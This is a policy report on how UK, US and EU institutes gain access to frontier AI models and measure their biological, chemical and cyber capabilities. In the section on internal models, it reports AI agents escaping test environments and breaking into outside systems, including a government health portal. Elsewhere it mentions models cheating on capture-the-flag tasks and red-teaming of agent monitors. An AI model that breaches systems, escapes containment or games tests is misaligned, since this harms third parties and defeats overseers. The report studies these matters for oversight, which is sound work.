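4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. Release to partners can come much earlier, since Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations and not to the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government only a weekend and still be within the framework.

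The section does not cover biology, chemistry, nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. A model that could coach a novice through restricted laboratory work but was only average at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold, and nobody in the government would get the 30 days with it. CAISSI could still test the model if it had its own agreement with the developer, because its remit includes biological and chemical weapons.

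The omission matters less if models that are dangerous in one field tend to be dangerous in others. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be strong at many things, so a cyber threshold may catch most of the models that are also worrying in biology. Officials who have a covered model for a month could also test its abilities in biology. The order does not forbid this, but it does not require it either, and the agencies in charge were chosen for their knowledge of cyber security and finance. NIST, where the people with the broader remit work, only has to be consulted, through the commerce secretary, and the order does not mention the centre at all. Some officials complained to the Hindustan Times's sources that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

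Mingyan Liu criticises the choice of the NSA on other grounds in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the agency's director both helps to set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the evaluations. Because the threshold is classified, a company may also be unable to tell whether its model qualifies without coming forward. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

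*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the August deadline. It was unclear when, or whether, the White House would publish the details, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

"Voluntary" needs some qualification, because the administration has other ways of getting what it wants. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, and the ban lasted until the end of the month, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In the same month, before any framework existed,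 officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that both companies now need government approval for their lists of early partners, despite the White House's statements about choice.

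A developer that has watched a rival lose its newest products for over two weeks has a strong reason to volunteer access to its models. So in practice, the American government can probably examine any closed American model it really wants to. The officials in office at the time decide whether to look for anything besides hacking ability.

### The European Union: access by law

The EU AI Office can legally demand access to models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the office, require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any further information needed to check that the model complies with the law. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the developer's answers leave compliance unclear, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can request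 access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

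The office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but an article on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's account is more reliable, because he is a partner in a firm that represents model providers and he describes the request itself. His date was also a Monday, and the office is less likely to have sent requests on the 29th, a Saturday.

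According to Mondaq, the office sent two sets of questions. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes fines for providers of general-purpose models who ignore such requests, although companies may leave some simple requests about other AI systems unanswered.

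These requests only collect documents, and a capability the developer has missed will not be in them. The office would need to test the model to find it, and there is no public sign that it has tested one under Article 92 yet. According to Mondaq's article, companies should expect such evaluations in future. Mätzler wrote on 2 December that the office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, which suggests it is preparing for evaluations, though one could already be under way in private.

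The European powers have two other limits. Neither article gives the office a testing period before release, so it could easily be the last of the three institutes to see a new model. The Act is also the strongest access law that any of the three institutes has, but it applies only to models that a company places on the EU market. It probably did not cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

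| | UK AISI | CAISSI | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary framework | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | No | Yes, with fines |
| When it sees a model | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No set period before release |
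| Capabilities in scope | Cyber, chemical, biological, autonomy and others | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber only | All systemic risks, including loss of control |
| Known weak point | Washington can interrupt it | Publishes little since June 2026 | Closed models only | No known test of a model so far |

### Open-weight and foreign models

Chinese companies that publish their models' weights have no agreements with the UK AISI or CAISI, but the institutes don't need agreements to test these models. They can download the models, run them on their own computers for as long as they like, and try to strip out the safeguards without asking permission. In some ways this is better access than they have to any closed model, though they get it no earlier than the public does.

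Both institutes have used this opportunity. CAISSI, under its previous name, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. In July the UK AISI compared leading open and closed models on cyber tasks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that month also found that the model trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

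This estimate gives a rough idea of how much time access to closed models gives defenders to prepare. Suppose the UK AISI tests a closed model in March, a month before its release, and finds that it can carry out a kind of network attack that no earlier model could. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability between August and November. Software makers and the NCSC would have five to eight months from the test to prepare. If the institute could test only models it could download, it would discover the ability when attackers could already use it.

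The estimate rests on only a few models and one institute's cyber tasks, and the gap could be quite different in biology or persuasion. Two models are little evidence that the gap is closing permanently. Still, even seven months, the upper end of the estimate, is short compared with the time governments take to pass a law or hospitals take to replace old computers.

Testing a model after its weights are public can inform people, but nobody can withdraw the model in response. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, so if a tester finds something dangerous, the developer can add a filter, block an account or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. When a model is open-weight, each copy runs on its owner's computer. The developer can remove the file from its website but cannot delete the copies, see what their owners are doing or make them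 install a safer version. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that MPs heard the same point in evidence, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists irreversible release among the gaps in British safeguards.

Late findings can still help software companies fix the kinds of flaws the model is good at finding, and help DNA suppliers watch for the kinds of sequences it helps people design. But the findings may go out of date, because users can keep changing the model. In October 2026 the UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This worked well and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A model that fails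 a dangerous task at release may therefore pass it a month later, after someone else has fine-tuned it.

Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. But White House officials told leading AI companies that the government planned to review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. One possible reason is that American open-weight models compete with Chinese ones that no American official can review before release, so a delay might send users to the Chinese models. That concern would be reasonable for a model no stronger than those already available to download, but it would be a poor reason to skip the review of an open-weight model clearly stronger than any before it, because a mistake there would be permanent.

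A tester can buy access to a foreign closed model, such as a Chinese company's chatbot, but only after its release and with its safeguards on. The model also runs on servers where the company can watch the tests and change the model between them.

### Models that stay inside the developer

All three institutes' access is largely tied to model releases, but developers can use a model themselves long before they release it, and may never release it. Their staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

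A model can also do harm during testing, before its release. Australian officials disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files. According to Mint, the portal was one of several systems that models reportedly targeted during testing. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An institute that received either company's model 30 days before release might have been too late to prevent these break-ins.

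The executive order allows developers to submit a model still under development to find out whether it crosses the cyber threshold. But the period of government access is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it has no start date if the company plans no such release. The AI Act's focus on models placed on the market creates a similar problem for the EU AI Office. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists weak controls on training and internal use as a gap, and wants safeguards to apply during development.

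The UK AISI has gained some access by invitation. Its Control Red Team, which plays the attacker, has been testing the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents. This gives a government body some view of what happens inside the companies before release, which testing the finished model would not. But the institute sees only the companies that let it in. If a developer kept its strongest model for its own staff and told nobody else, neither the UK AISI nor CAISI would have a legal right to find out that the model existed.

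## Measuring help with biological and chemical weapons

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to find out whether the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It can't give people the model and wait to see whether they make one, so testers use substitutes. They give the model exam questions, ask it why an experiment failed, or have it write a laboratory plan. They also watch untrained people do harmless laboratory work with the model's help, which costs much more. The later tests in this list are closer to what an attacker would have to do, but none fully reproduces it.

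Testers need to measure uplift, as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, in effect recommends. An exam score can't measure uplift because the exam includes no comparison with people working without the model.

### Questions, advice and written plans

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. Its simplest chemistry and biology tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. As a baseline, the institute tested people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best model was about 60% ahead of them, while performance in chemistry lagged somewhat behind.

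That 60% is a relative figure. A score 60% higher than the experts' 38% is about 61%, so out of every hundred questions, the best model got roughly 23 more right than the experts did, but still got about 39 wrong.

Tests of this kind show that a model holds specialist knowledge, and they are cheap enough to run on every new release, but they become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many tasks in the existing biology tests no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. Developers could once use a low score to help rule out danger, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that they lost this option once models began to beat experts on most of these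 tests.

Troubleshooting questions are closer to what someone working in a laboratory needs. The UK AI Security Institute describes a common experimental problem and asks what went wrong. Human experts scored 44% on the biology version, and the best models scored a little over 80%. By late 2025, every frontier model the institute tested did better than the experts. Some questions include photographs and imitate the way a novice would ask, and models overtook the experts on those too in mid-2025. AI models also do much of the grading, and the institute says checking the graders is still a large part of its work on methods.

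Results on other tests are similar. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the American nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 troubleshooting questions. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the newest models as of May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

A harder task is to write a protocol, or step-by-step instructions for a piece of laboratory work. The UK AISI has AI graders mark each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means the protocol lacks something essential and would fail. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then had "select protocols" tested in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material, to check the marks, but it doesn't say how many. At that point, the models still failed at other planning tasks. For instance, they could find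 the data for a biological design in online databases but struggled to put a whole design together.

In the institute's most striking study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means getting live virus from genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level). The study tested whether the novices could write a protocol, and the institute does not claim that any of them recovered a virus. It used laboratory work to check the marking of AI-generated protocols.

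### Differences, ratios and odds

The 4.7 figure is an odds ratio, so how much likelier the model made success depends on how many people succeed without it. People often misread the figure as "almost five times likelier". If 20 people in 100 succeed with the internet, the odds of success are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or about 54 successes in 100, which is 2.7 times as many. If only 5 in 100 succeed with the internet, the same odds ratio raises that to about 20, or four times as many. Either would be a large effect, but the institute gives no success rates alongside its figure, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

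"Uplift" can mean at least two quantities. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the internet alone and *p*₂ is the rate with a model as well, uplift can be the difference, *p*₂ − *p*₁, in percentage points, or the ratio, *p*₂ ÷ *p*₁. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study estimated or how the study worked.

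A ratio can make a small change look large. Suppose 1 in 1,000 untrained people could complete a very difficult procedure with the internet, and 5 in 1,000 could with a model. The success rate would be five times as high, but only 0.4 percentage points higher. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 if ten people in the world were trying, and from one to five if a thousand were.

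Quoting only the difference can mislead in the other direction, because 0.4 points sounds negligible but four extra successes could be a catastrophe. To estimate the risk from either number, an institute also has to know how many people would try and how much harm a success would do. Laboratory trials can't provide that information, so the institute has to get it from intelligence services and public health specialists.

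### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI, SecureBio and others, reports the largest recent relative improvement. The researchers gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used several frontier models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

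Even with the best AI models of the time, the novices got most questions wrong. A newsletter article, *Novice Uplift?*, puts their success rates at about 5% without models and 17% with them. The ratio of these rates is 3.4, which differs from the published figure, presumably because that figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks.

The study was also small. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding task each. Some participants had worked on testing language models before, so they were probably better at using them than an ordinary member of the public.

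Novices with AI models beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 28%, while newer models have scored 55% or more on their own. Participants asked poor questions, overruled good answers, or didn't know which of several answers to trust. A trial with human participants therefore measures the model and its users together, and its result can rise as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially harmful information despite the models' safeguards.

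### Novices in the laboratory

Before 2025, published trials of novices doing physical laboratory work were rare and had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off.

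The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, the basics of using a language model. They received a goal for each task and a list of everything in the storeroom, including things they didn't need, and could try as often as they liked. The judges didn't know which group had produced each sample.

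The researchers' preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%). Chance could easily produce this difference.

The model group showed signs of a benefit at earlier stages. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The result fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers tested only for an improvement and made several comparisons, so this is not strong evidence. Across the four tasks after basic pipette training, the model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled the tasks,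 they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Setting the two studies side by side shows how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Study and task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, problems at a computer | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
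| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Models helped about as much with growing cells as with the computer problems when the gain is measured in percentage points. When it is measured as a ratio, the gain on the computer problems looks nearly three times as large, mostly because so few people could solve them without a model.

#### How many people a trial needs

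The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect on its main outcome. Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (its power), and only a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none (its significance level). For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

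The 7.85 comes from the two error rates the researchers chose. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 25% rate requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.04, or about 46 people per group. Distinguishing 5% from 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. The second gap is a quarter the size of the first, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the trial has to be more than nine times as large.

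With about 76 people per group and a starting success rate of 5%, a trial can reliably detect a rise to roughly 20%, but not a doubling to 10%. Hong and colleagues expected this to be enough people because they had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its main result therefore rules out a large effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these, but provides little evidence about a moderate effect such as a doubling, which would still matter for a task like making a virus.

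#### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. The exam questions came from experts who knew the right terms and which details mattered, but a beginner whose cells are dying may leave out the one detail that would explain why.

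The newest evidence suggests that the models deserve more of the blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which SecureBio published on 6 November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at one task that begins with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them had completed the task, so it looked as though poor manual skill had stopped the other 44.

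But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the model group used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been 41%, not the 21% implied by the original figures. The 29 were probably more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials. Still, much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice, or a failure to get good advice.

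Bad advice from a model is a much shorter-lived obstacle than a novice's lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly written questions better. These findings concern the models' answers, and it would take another trial to show how much better novices now do. But they make the 2025 result a poor reason for confidence about today's models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on that trial for its evidence on how much models help novices in the laboratory, more than a year after the trial's last session.

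Some specialists never thought tacit knowledge was much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, which sells evaluations of this risk, but the trial lends their argument some support. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

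The UK AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies. It says that novices with a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has published no figures for this, and no comparison with people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues, however, found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they managed to grow cells. Persistent people probably both use a model more and succeed more, so even a clear link would be weak evidence that the models helped.

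#### Outside the trials

An attacker would have to do several things that these studies left out. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and a storeroom, so participants didn't have to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project or hide their work. The participants were paid volunteers, mostly undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None of them wanted to hurt anyone.

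Most of these omissions make the work in the trial easier than an attack would be, but others may make it understate the risk. A determined attacker might take longer than eight weeks, and people with some training may gain more from a model than novices do, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Doctoral students in well-run laboratories may therefore be better subjects for the next trial than untrained people at home. METR warns that such studies will be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is not obvious how to score an attempt at something new.

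Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records to predict them. The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and they were badly wrong about the models. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Given their record here, the doubling is a rough guess, but it shows that they did not expect the risk of an outbreak to rise in proportion to laboratory uplift.

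### Chemistry

Chemistry has had less attention than biology. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from a partnership that it and the American centre had announced in February 2025. The government chose to start with chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects that include molecular design and synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

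Earlier tests mostly used plainly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process might yield a useful product or a dangerous one, which makes them closer to what a careful attacker would ask. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%.

The company also found large differences between the models' and experts' assessments of how risky each question was. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially harmful. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. This part of DualChem tests safeguards, while the accuracy score measures ability. A model that scores 67% and answers nearly everything is more worrying than one that scores 80% but refuses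 the right people.

Sehwag said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. The published results measure how often models answer correctly, which is a sensible first thing to check and the easiest to find out. They don't show uplift, because no novices took part, with or without a model. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether 67% is alarming. Experts scored 48% on the British chemistry questions, but those were different questions.

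Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, deliberately or otherwise. This protects the test for a while, but not against real progress in chemistry, which has been fast. On 99 drug-research problems in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit and its newer GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%. If scores on DualChem rise similarly, the centre will need harder questions fairly soon.

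This chemical work includes no trial on the scale of the Active Site trial, and the exam results can't replace one. Chemistry poses its own problems with equipment, purity and safety, which a beginner might find easier or harder than keeping cells alive. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, suggests also testing whether models can help defenders, for example by recognising signs of a chemical threat in customs records or photographs of a factory. That could be useful to CISA's remaining chemical security staff, who can no longer inspect sites.

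### What the EU AI Office has commissioned

The EU AI Office has turned to outside contractors for its tests, with a €9.08 million tender for technical help in monitoring general-purpose models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* lists the tender's six parts. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Four others cover cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, and the last pays for software to test AI agents.

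For each type of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the office to work out how harm might happen, and set thresholds for concern. They then build new tests, which will be private to the European Commission, according to its official tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also design a standard procedure for assessing a model and watch for new risks.

FAR.AI, an American AI safety research nonprofit, leads the group that won the chemical and biological contract. It is to supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, which is building the biological tests, announced its role in February and said it had already won a contract for similar work from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). The other members include SaferAI and GovAI.

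None of the listed tasks is a laboratory trial with human participants. If the Commission split the money evenly, each part would get about €1.5 million, and a single trial like Active Site's would use roughly all of it. For now, the office will probably have to rely on trials run by others for evidence on what people do with a model's answers.

### What a sector regulator would need

A sector regulator that wanted to run its own laboratory trial would find it easier to get the money than the people to organise it. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, roughly a seventh of the £10 million the British government had set aside to help all its regulators respond to AI. The trial also took four people more than a year of full-time work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit participants and keep a laboratory running every weekday for two months.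 METR found that a shortage of people able to organise all this was a bigger obstacle than cost.

A trial able to detect a doubling from a 5% success rate would need about 860 participants. At 156 hours each, that is about 134,000 hours of paid laboratory time, compared with 24,000 in 2025. A regulator could run a much smaller trial by choosing a somewhat easier task, at which perhaps 30% of beginners succeed unaided. But someone would have to know which easier task still indicates how people would do on the dangerous one, and a regulator's own laboratory inspectors could help with that.

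The regulator would also need models with their safeguards off, which it can't count on getting without an agreement with the developer. It would also need someone to show the participants how to use the models well, since four hours of training evidently wasn't enough for everyone.

The Active Site trial also took so long that four frontier models came out while it was running, and developers usually allow only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the cheap tests still predict what people can do. Each new model would get only the cheap tests before release. This works only for closed models, because their developers can still tighten the safeguards after release if the next trial reveals a problem.

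Britain is building some of the necessary skills elsewhere. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised it up to £200 million more, much of it as credits for using their models. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a reprint of the government's text, the lab will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It will have biologists, AI specialists and access to models, which is most of what an uplift trial requires, but such trials are not among its first jobs.

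A regulator could also pay another organisation to do the work, as the institutes do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of AI help with cyberattacks, which the UK AISI commissioned RAND to run with 157 participants. To do the same, the regulator would need only a budget, a remit that allows this spending, and a few people able to tell a sound trial from a weak one. But it would have few suppliers to choose from. One of them, SecureBio, wrote the best-known virology test, worked on the computer-based trial, helped to reanalyse the laboratory one, and builds biological tests for both the US government and the EU. If its staff have overlooked some way of misusing biology, several governments may have overlooked it too.

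## Measuring cyber capability

Hacking tests need no laboratory or volunteers, so an institute can run them far more often than a trial with novices. The tester gives a model a computer connected to a target, tells it what to obtain, and checks whether it succeeded. Some tests are short challenges that each need one skill, while others are simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. Testers can also summarize results from many tasks as a single length of time, called a time horizon.

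### Single-skill challenges

Security specialists have long practised on capture-the-flag challenges, and AI testers borrowed the format. The designer hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in some software. A model that submits the flag has normally found the weakness, but it may have cheated. The UK AISI has seen cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice tasks need less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically need more than ten. The institute reports that the best models solved just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 it tested the first model that could solve an expert task.

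In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. The model solved expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The limit per attempt was 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on these tasks and 2.5 million on the apprentice tasks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

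Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised these challenges as unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Even the hardest of them also tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to get many steps right in a row. If a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time and can't retry, it will complete the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete the attack about 38% of the time. Models can usually retry a failed step, so real results won't follow this arithmetic closely. But a modest gain in single skills can turn a model that almost never finishes an attack into one that often does.

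### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. Experts at the UK AISI build the computers and services and arrange their weaknesses into a chain. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could gain that access itself.

One of the institute's early ranges had nine flags. The institute gave results for the first three in its December 2025 report. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three but rarely found the other two.

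The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the UK AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps, so counting steps gives testers some warning before a model can complete the whole attack.

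Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failure is poor evidence about how well it can attack operational technology.

This result soon went out of date. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, provided by Anthropic, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the institute had tested Mythos Preview only once, it would still have listed Cooling Tower as beyond the model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and was the second model to complete one of these attacks from end to end.

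### Time horizons and doubling times

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The UK AISI calculates it from its single-skill challenges. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's success rates to find the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the time horizon was 16 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed, since the model might take two minutes or an hour on a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

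The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' time horizon to double. If the horizon grows from *H*₁ to *H*₂ over *t* months, the doubling time is:

*D* = *t* ÷ log₂(*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 minutes, and nine months later a new one reaches 60 minutes. The horizon has grown 3.75-fold, which is about 1.9 doublings (log₂ 3.75), so the doubling time is about 4.7 months (9 ÷ 1.9). With more than two models, the institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each point in time and takes the doubling time from the curve.

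In November 2025 the UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering. An agency planning two years ahead from a horizon of 16 minutes would expect it to reach about two hours on the first estimate and about nine hours on the second.

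The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that the institute calculated from METR's data on software tasks. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

The institute had also nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure these models. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If a model passes everything, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 150. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates their ability. Without the limit, they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

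### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find, but they deliberately left none in this one. AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026.

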